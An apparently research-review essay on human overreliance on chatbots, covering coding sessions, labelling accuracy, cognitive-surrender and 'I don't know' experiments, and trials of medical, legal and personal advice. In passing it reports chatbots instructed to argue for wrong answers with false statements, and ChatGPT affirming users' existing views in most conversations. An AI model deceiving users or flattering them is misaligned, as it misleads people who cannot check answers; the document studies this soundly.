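Programming sessions provide the strongest evidence in these records against the claim that people rely on chatbots most where they know least. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the field.

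If reliance means the amount of work someone hands over, these experts relied on Claude more than novices did. They may be better at writing instructions that need no follow-up, and they may feel safe delegating a large job because they expect to notice if it goes wrong. Like the expert in the earlier example, they may still accept fewer wrong answers, even if they accept more answers overall.

Programming is also unusually easy to check. Even a beginner can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, though they may miss a security flaw in one that runs. Software is a large part of ordinary chatbot use as well. Shao and colleagues, whose sample left out Claude Code, found 117,544 conversations in which Claude was teaching the user something. Software development accounted for 18% of these, and health and lifestyle for another 18%. Similarly, Pew found that about as many American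 adults use chatbots for work as for medical advice.

### How far to trust the labels

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's reading of the conversations. Labels for topics are safer to rely on than labels for how the model behaved or how users felt. In the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that when it tested its labelling tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their assigned category. That test covered only topics, and Anthropic warns against citing its accuracy figures to support the other kinds of label. It adds that Claude tends to report a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't let it answer that there is none.

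Shao and colleagues had only a limited check on Claude's labels. For each question they put to Claude, they labelled ten conversations by hand from WildChat, one of the public collections that Biswas and Lin used. Claude at first agreed with them 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until it agreed on all ten. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%, and this score is weaker evidence because the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit the conversations.

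WildChat also leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic reports that some questions from its outside partners worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw those conversations, so they could not find such errors by reading them. This is a reason to trust the broad pattern in the Stanford results, such as the near doubling of conversation length, more than the exact percentages for how users engaged.

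Biswas and Lin could read the conversations they studied. One reviewer agreed with 92% of the model's labels for challenging, 89% for checking and 81% for accepting. Nobody measured how many challenges or checks the model missed, so the true rate of questioning could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

The users are not typical either. The guidance study and the Stanford study cover only people who use Claude, and the Stanford sample left out business customers. One of the two public collections contains only conversations that people chose to share, and few people would publish a chat about their debts or a rash. If people keep their most personal questions private, the public data will underrepresent the subjects in which lay users most need protection.

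Anthropic supplied the Stanford data and paid for the labelling, which is a reason for caution. The agreement allowed the company to review the work only for privacy, confidential information, potential misuse and accuracy, and Shao and colleagues say the findings and conclusions are their own. Anthropic has released the aggregate data, so others can check the arithmetic but not the labels.

### A study that would measure whether users could check

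None of these studies measured whether users could have checked the answers they received. A model can estimate a user's knowledge from their writing, but a nurse asking in plain words on behalf of a neighbour would look like a lay user. To find out, researchers would have to study the users as well as their conversations.

Researchers might recruit 2,000 volunteers to share their chatbot conversations for a month and log the questions they took elsewhere, whether to a search engine, a friend or a professional. The conversations alone would mostly confirm that people ask about things they don't know, but with the log, the researchers could see whether the questions each person took to a chatbot were harder for that person to check than the ones they took elsewhere.

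A few days after a sampled conversation, the researchers would ask the volunteer what they had done with the answer and whether they had checked it anywhere. Anthropic proposes such follow-up interviews to learn what people do after receiving guidance. To estimate how often the volunteer detects errors, the researchers would then show them ten new answers on the same subject, five with errors planted by specialists, and ask which they would act on. The answers must be new because the volunteer may have learned more about the original one since reading it. Specialists would also grade the original answers without knowing who had asked for them.

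The most useful comparison would be of the same person across topics. If the electrician catches four of five planted errors about wiring but none about medicines, the researchers could see which topic she asks about more often and on which she accepts more of the chatbot's answers. Five errors are too few to show much about one person, but averages across thousands of volunteers would be informative.

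Such a study is difficult because good models make few mistakes. If each volunteer contributed ten graded answers and 5% were wrong, the researchers would collect 20,000 answers, including about 1,000 errors. Suppose half of those errors were in subjects the volunteers knew well and half in subjects they did not. The researchers could then reliably distinguish a group that acted on 40% of its wrong answers from one that acted on 50%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same effort would yield about 200 errors, too few to detect that difference reliably. Researchers would then have to supply wrong answers themselves to learn how people respond to them.

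## Experiments on accepting wrong answers

To study how people respond to wrong answers, experimenters choose questions with known answers, decide which ones the chatbot will get wrong, and count how often people accept its answer. They also need to know how people do without the chatbot, since some would make the same mistake alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment. Researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's output and measured overreliance as the difference between people's scores with and without the chatbot.

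Most of these experiments use reasoning puzzles or general knowledge, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

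In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and another 238 could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation. Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

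The 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants who worked alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, about 14 percentage points worse than working alone. If the wrong answers affected only participants who opened the chatbot, which they did in 53% of cases, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. So in roughly one in four of those cases, the faulty chatbot led someone to miss a puzzle they would have solved alone, and most of the other people who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

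Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among those who worked alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the rest.

These puzzles are easy to check. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball can see that 10 cents is wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people often accept answers they could have checked, which is different from the claim that they rely on chatbots most for answers they cannot check.

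The results on reasoning ability come closer to that second claim. Participants also took a two-minute reasoning test, and for those who scored one standard deviation higher, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 77% lower. For those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, the odds were about three and a half times as high. In another of the experiments, with 485 people, reasoning scores did not predict how often people followed the chatbot overall. This suggests that better reasoners had a higher detection rate, meaning they were better at recognising when the chatbot was wrong, and were not more suspicious of it in general.

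Shaw and Nave then tested whether payment and feedback would help people do better. They gave 238 of 450 online participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they were right. Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
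| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants who received payment and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% among the others, and did not become warier of right ones. This may reflect better reasoning in general rather than better resistance to the chatbot, because payment and feedback improved people's unaided reasoning even more than their performance against a faulty chatbot. Compared with working alone, having a wrong chatbot to hand lowered performance by about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them. The increase may be chance, since each person answered only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the results don't show which one helped, and an ordinary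 user with a medical question gets no comparable feedback.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants on whether people decline to commit to an answer they cannot check. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

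In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen without their asking, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

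People with the AI attempted more questions and got fewer right. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, they answered 9% correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, they rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people to be careful. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. With a reminder of this rule on every question, the share of questions people declined rose from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Paid participants also asked the AI about fewer questions (4.5 of the six, down from 5.3), and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Based on these averages, the typical paid participant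 lost about 3 cents over six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This seems too strong. Participants had little way of knowing how bad the advice was, and when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on all but the hardest one. Someone used to such models has good reason to expect the advice to be right, and so would have no reason to say "I don't know" after getting it.

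The drop in right answers is harder to excuse. On about 18 questions in every 100, people would have answered correctly on their own but did not with the AI. Many of them presumably remembered the film, at least vaguely, but accepted the AI's confident answer over their own correct memory.

### Whether people who know less accept more

To find out whether ignorance makes people more accepting of wrong answers, researchers need to compare people or questions that differ in how much the person already knows. The most informative experiments on this are in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular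 answer, right or wrong, and answered again.

People switched to the chatbot's answer much more often when they were unsure of their own. In one experiment, the last discussion was about a question on which the participant had very little confidence (23% on average). The chatbot argued for the opposite answer, and 89% of participants adopted it. In another experiment, the last discussion was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, and it persuaded participants who got no feedback 44% of the time. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a person who is nearly guessing might well pick the other answer if asked again.

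Confidence also affected whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 cases in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant, leaving out those where its earlier record could have influenced the result.

| Participant's initial confidence | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
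| 90% | 60% | 77% |

In estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the cases, people at 50% confidence followed the chatbot about equally often whether it was right or wrong. At 90% confidence, they were noticeably better at resisting its errors, but most still gave up a right answer when the chatbot contradicted it.

This is the best evidence so far that people accept more answers, and miss more errors, when they are less sure of the subject. But people's confidence often didn't match their knowledge. Many of the questions were misleading, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When Jones and colleagues looked at expertise instead, the pattern disappeared. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right at the start, but the chatbot changed their minds just as often. Only 3% of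 the ratings were "advanced", though, so these results compare people who knew nothing of a subject with people who had perhaps taken a course in it, and are weak evidence about experts such as physicists.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study of workplace security, shows more clearly how subject knowledge helps people spot wrong answers. People carried out tasks with a chatbot's help, and one version of the chatbot gave deliberately bad advice. Most of the people who used that version recognised that its advice to disable the screen lock was wrong, because they already knew that screens should lock. But the version meant to give good advice also invented some instructions, and the people who received these did not question them. The researchers noticed the invented instructions only when they read the conversation logs afterwards. Overall, people completed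 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice, and some followed advice they distrusted.

For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Requests for the AI's advice were associated with lower self-confidence and higher confidence in the AI. In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would receive the advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. If doubt prompts people to look for a second source, the advice may remove that doubt before they look.

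The researchers had also deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the deleted step. Most adults know roughly how to organise a dinner party, so ignorance probably doesn't explain this. An omission is hard to catch because there is no false statement to disagree with. The person has to think of the missing item unprompted, and a long, orderly list gives them little reason to try.

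An earlier experiment suggests that explanations do not make up for missing knowledge. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI model suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model. The highlights reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. The benefit faded as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made overreliance worse.

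If a biography plainly describes a teacher, the highlights may reveal that the model gave too much weight to a stray word. If it could describe either a physician or a surgeon, the highlights show why the model chose "surgeon" but not whether that is right. Explanations did help on the hard mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where anyone could check the answer by tracing the route.

Zhang and colleagues defined a hard decision as one on which participants working without the AI disagreed, so the experiment did not directly compare people who knew more with people who knew less. They cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations of this kind led to more appropriate reliance when participants knew a good deal about the task, but not in a second task they knew less about.

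All these studies relied on the knowledge or confidence people already had, so other differences between the people, or between the questions, could explain part of the results. For a stronger test, researchers could teach half of a group the basics of household wiring and the other half the basics of drug interactions, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers about both. If ignorance makes people more accepting, each half should accept more wrong answers about the subject it did not study.

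### Why feedback matters so much

Jones and colleagues also varied the chatbot's record. For some participants it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier discussions, and for others it had argued for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they relied less on the chatbot that had been wrong. In the last discussion, where they were unsure of the answer, 95% adopted the answer of the chatbot that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

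On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot was wrong, people who got no feedback gave 3 to the one with the perfect record and 4 to the one that had always been wrong, but this difference did not change what they did. People also started out inclined to follow the chatbot. In an experiment with American adults recruited online, 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first discussion switched to its answer, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. They relied on the chatbot before it had any record, and only learning of its failures reduced that reliance.

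With a credence good, the user may never find out whether the answer was right. If the electrician behaves like Jones's participants, she will get better at judging when to rely on the chatbot for wiring, where she soon sees results, but her reliance on it for medicines will not change.

### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments from Aalto University in Finland, which suggest that understanding AI does not protect people from overestimating how well they do with its help. The experiments had 246 and 452 participants, who solved logic problems like those in the American law school entrance test, with or without a language model. In the first, the model raised scores by about 3 points, but people who used it still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a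 pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. With the model's help, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so people who did well no longer judged their own scores much more accurately than people who did badly.

The Aalto researchers also found that participants who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Perhaps they trusted their skill at using the model and mistook its fluent reasoning for their own success. This finding concerns self-assessment, however, and other evidence on whether such people accept wrong answers is more favourable. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people could also search the web. Those who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, while those who said they were familiar with the topic did worse.

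Knowledge of AI and knowledge of a subject help users in different ways. A software engineer who builds language models may know roughly how often they are wrong and which kinds of questions they get wrong. She can use that to decide when to ask a pharmacist, but not to work out whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. If all she knows is that chatbots make mistakes, she will be warier of right and wrong answers alike, whereas the pharmacist can reject a wrong answer and keep the rest.

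*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an early study using logic problems, concluded that people who overrate their own competence can rely on AI less appropriately. Such people are likely to reject good advice. Many of these experiments ask participants to rate their own familiarity with the subject, so they probably mix people who can catch an error with people who only think they can.

### Planted errors and real ones

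The chatbots in these experiments were wrong far more often than current models are. In Shaw and Nave's experiments about half of the answers were wrong, and in those of Marcoccia and colleagues nearly all were. *The Decision to Verify* was meant to use questions from a public collection that earlier models had failed, but current models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

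Jones's participants barely adjusted unless someone told them the right answers, so in experiments without feedback, high error rates probably have little effect on how often people follow a wrong answer. If high error rates did make participants suspicious of the chatbot, the experiments would understate overreliance.

Whether following a chatbot is a mistake, however, depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants got 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people used and followed the chatbot in the same way at other error rates, access would lower their scores only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time, and they would get 69% right if it were wrong 5% of the time. Behavior that looks like surrender in the laboratory could therefore be a good policy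 with a good model, at least where one wrong answer does no more harm than one right answer does good, which is true of puzzles but not of questions about warfarin.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants stood to gain or lose 10 or 20 cents a question, or nothing at all, and few people would spend two minutes checking an answer for that. Payment reduced overreliance in both sets of experiments that used it, so people would probably be more careful when their own health or money was at risk. But care helps less when someone lacks the knowledge to check an answer, and how much less can't be measured with puzzles that people can solve by thinking a little longer.

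Shaw and Nave's chatbot made the mistakes that people were already inclined to make. Jones's was instructed to persuade, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. A chatbot's ordinary errors will not always match the user's hunch, and the chatbot may change its answer when the user objects. In these respects, the experiments probably exaggerate how readily people accept ordinary errors.

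In another respect, these experiments may understate the problem. When experimenters choose at random which answers will be wrong, errors are as likely on questions people know something about as on questions they don't. Real errors are probably less evenly spread. The only one of the six film questions that all three leading models failed to answer correctly was about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a lesser-known film that few participants are likely to have seen. If models tend to fail on obscure subjects, which users also know least about, a larger share of real errors will reach people who cannot recognise them.

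## Trials with health, legal and personal advice

Trials with puzzles and film trivia show how readily people accept a chatbot's answer, but such questions don't require an expert. Other trials have used the kinds of questions that people take to doctors, lawyers and friends. Most recorded what people thought of the advice or what they said they would do with it. Only a few can show whether the advice left people better off, which depends on what they would have done without a chatbot.

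### Telling good medical answers from bad ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers can tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones. The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and put them to GPT-3, an early language model. Four doctors graded GPT-3's answers as high-accuracy (56%) or low-accuracy (44%). In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers from GPT-3 or a doctor, without knowing which.

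| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Readers judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time, so they detected about 13% of them, close to the 10% assumed for a lay user in the earlier illustrations. They also rejected accurate answers 5% of the time. Neither their willingness to follow the advice nor their inclination to see a doctor afterwards differed reliably between the three groups. Shekar and colleagues count such visits as a harm because some would be unnecessary, but a doctor can also catch a wrong answer.

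The true detection rate for plainly wrong answers may be higher than 13%. An answer could land in the low-accuracy group because most of the four doctors marked it "maybe", even if none of them called it wrong. The four doctors also knew they were grading an AI, and three of them marked GPT-3 down heavily. Six other doctors graded answers from GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. So some of the answers that readers were supposed to reject may have been acceptable.

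The HealthTap answers were also a weak standard of comparison. One, about taping an American footballer's fingers, is full of typing errors, and readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but nothing in the experiment suggests that lay readers would find the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Deciding whether to see a doctor

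Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to consult anyone else. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models advise patients on this decision, cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they wanted help making it. Deciding what care someone needs, and how soon, is called triage.

Language models alone are somewhat better at triage than lay people alone. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found language models were right in 58% to 76% of cases and lay people in 47% to 62%. A lay person who simply copied the model's answer would therefore usually be slightly more accurate.

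In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice from software helps people decide what care to seek. They gave each of 600 people in Germany, none of them a medical professional, one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem themselves. They then read advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

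In the group that saw ChatGPT's advice, 54.8% chose correctly before reading it and 54.2% afterwards. In the group that saw Ada's, the share rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. A second look at the case probably explains little of this gain, because the ChatGPT group had one as well and did not improve. Lay people can evidently benefit from medical advice they have little means of judging. Ada had got 19 of the 27 cases right in an earlier test, or about 70%, so participants who copied it every time would have improved by about 17 percentage points, rather than the 11 they gained.

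The ChatGPT result is harder to interpret because an unchanged average could mean that participants ignored the advice, or that it corrected about as many people as it misled. The result can't be due to participants forgetting to mention a symptom, because the researchers wrote the message to ChatGPT and included the whole description.

The form of the answers may be part of the problem. The researchers also watched 24 other people use ChatGPT or Ada for themselves. Some thought the answers were too generic, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. *CARE-Bench* describes an answer of this kind. A user writes only that they feel dizzy, and the reply mixes relevant medical information with several possible actions. The most useful step at that point, a question about the symptoms, comes at the end, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

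All mistakes also count equally in accuracy figures for triage. Someone who stays in bed with a heart attack counts as one error, the same as someone who goes to the emergency department with a bruise. A cautious chatbot could therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes but cause many unnecessary trips, leaving its users' accuracy unchanged.

By early 2026, newer models were not clearly better at giving care-seeking advice. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models did no better overall. Models that reason step by step before answering were better, though, at recognising complaints that people could treat at home. Stronger models have appeared since. The tests also involved no patients, so they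 cannot show how a worried person would have interpreted the advice.

### What patients leave out

An answer can also go wrong because the model lacks an important fact. If the electrician asks only whether ibuprofen helps a sore knee, "yes" is a fair answer. The model can take her warfarin into account only if she mentions it, either unprompted or in response to a follow-up question.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own words and a well-organised case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study cited in the paper, doctors who had read the referral letter and questioned the patient reached what became their final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new cases. Many tests of medical chatbots start from an already organised case, so a model can score well without asking any questions.

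When a model does ask for context, it gives the user a question she can answer. The electrician can't judge whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but she can say what her father takes. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes interviews in which people valued such questions even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a further study, 130 people preferred a prototype that asks for context to its underlying model, and found it more helpful and efficient. These were opinions of the conversation, though, and don't show that the answers were accurate. Shekar's readers also thought well of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers.

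### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with advice from three lawyers. It used 18 short cases in British traffic, planning and property law, based on questions people had asked online. ChatGPT answered all of them, and the lawyers answered those in their own specialities. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Half knew whether a lawyer or a language model had written it.

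| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source unknown (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source known (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source unknown, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers', and so did a second group of participants. The preference was small, at half a point or less. Among people who knew the source, the two ratings did not clearly differ. Labeling the advice seems to have raised the lawyers' ratings more than it lowered ChatGPT's, which were about the same with or without the label.

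In a third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer by a lawyer and one by ChatGPT, they would have correctly identified which was which 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Shekar's readers did no better than chance at the same task with medical answers. But recognising an AI's style is a different skill from recognising its mistakes.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, but their published examples suggest that the choice of answer sometimes mattered a good deal. In one, a council has refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence and insists on timber. ChatGPT advises complying and cites several sections of planning law. The lawyer explains that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right,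 many homeowners who followed ChatGPT's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build.

In another case, someone asks about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT describes an offence of obstructing the road without correcting the name. The lawyer concludes that the ticket probably refers to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a local traffic order. A lay user who garbles a question is unlikely to notice that the answer is based on the mistake.

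The experiment had a flaw that may have favoured ChatGPT. Three of its answers began with words such as "As a lawyer", and the researchers removed those words only for the guessing experiment. Schneiders and colleagues also suggest that people mistook complicated language for quality, since ChatGPT's answers were harder to read. That would not explain the medical results, where readers found the AI's answers easier to understand. The participants also had no dispute of their own, and someone with a house at stake might be harder to convince.

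### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done about their own problems. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in the eight main groups discussed their health, career or relationships, while those in the control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered a second survey.

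Of the people who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that following advice often meant doing something fairly easy. Across all the groups, people who had discussed health followed the advice 73.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. This only weakly supports the idea that people accept more advice on subjects they know less about. The lower figure for careers fits the idea, since most people know more about their job than about medicine. But people also know their own relationships better than a chatbot can, and they followed advice about them almost as often as advice about health.

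People followed advice about equally often at low and high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate how consequential, how reversible and how time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the rating was high or very high, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But the data don't show who confirmed the advice elsewhere before acting on it, so people may have checked more when more was at stake.

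Participants also received little bad advice. A filter replaced replies that looked harmful before anyone saw them. A review found that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages had contained potentially harmful advice, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one such message without the filter. The trial is good evidence of reliance, but with so little bad advice it can't show how much of that reliance was overreliance. Participants followed the advice at these rates even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution.

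The advice had no lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. Those who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

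*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. People who reject badly justified advice can still accept a wrong answer that comes with plausible reasons.

### Preferring the adviser without changing course

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed people making a decision about money instead of asking them to remember one. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

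People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice made no difference. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with no advice, ChatGPT could have lowered the average pledge by as much as about £10 or raised it by as much as about £1.

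ChatGPT seems to have shifted towards its users' views more than it shifted theirs, which may explain the small effect. In the chat logs, it affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

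This may also explain part of the 75.6% in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. If a chatbot approves of a plan that someone already had, she can truthfully report following its advice even though it changed nothing. Self-reports would then overstate how much chatbots influence people. But the lottery is weak evidence about subjects in which people are lay users, because people know best how generous they want to be, whereas the electrician has no settled preference about drug interactions for a chatbot to endorse.

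### When there is no expert to ask

For someone who can't get a doctor or a lawyer, a chatbot should be compared with what they would use instead, such as a web search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people reach the right decision 50% of the time with a web search, 70% with a chatbot and 90% with a professional. The chatbot then prevents 20 wrong decisions in every 100 for people who would otherwise have searched the web, but causes 20 in every 100 for people who would otherwise have seen a professional. On these figures, chatbots do more good than harm as long as fewer than half of their users would otherwise have seen a professional. That threshold would change if one group had more serious problems than the other.

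Few trials have measured the first two of those percentages. The German triage trial compared people's choices with their own earlier ones, so it gives the best available evidence on how chatbot advice compares with no help. It found no benefit from ChatGPT in 2024, although the gain from Ada shows that a benefit was possible. The control group in the AI Security Institute's trial also talked to a chatbot, so the absence of lasting benefit there does not show that people would have done as well without discussing their problems. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a much larger study, in which 13,917 people discussed symptoms with an AI agent. All of them used one of five versions of the agent, so the study was suited to finding the best version but not to testing whether any version is better than a search engine.

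In Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people worked on written cases with either a chatbot or a conventional internet search, according to the trial's registry entry. The university completed the trial in July 2025 but does not appear to have published the results.

Without such results, there is little reason to assume that people believe chatbots more readily than the web. In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, respondents rated health information from every type of online source similarly for trust and quality. Someone without a doctor could use one source to check another, but only 5 of the 214 respondents had used an AI tool to check what they found through search engines and health websites.

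A chatbot's speed is itself an advantage in legal advice. In one case that Schneiders and colleagues used, a neighbour's builder had arrived that morning with a digger, apparently to knock down a house without permission. The lawyers often took days or weeks to supply their one-paragraph answers, while ChatGPT answered almost instantly. In a case this urgent, mediocre advice may be more useful than excellent advice that arrives after the demolition.

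The evidence on financial advice is more directly encouraging. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports research by Taha Choukhmane, an economist there, which found that if people followed AI's advice, their saving, spending and investing would move closer to what standard economic models prescribe. The advice was weaker on adjusting spending after a change in income and on rebalancing investments. These results assume that people follow the advice. Choukhmane compares the outcomes with people's present habits, which is the relevant comparison for those who would never have hired an adviser.

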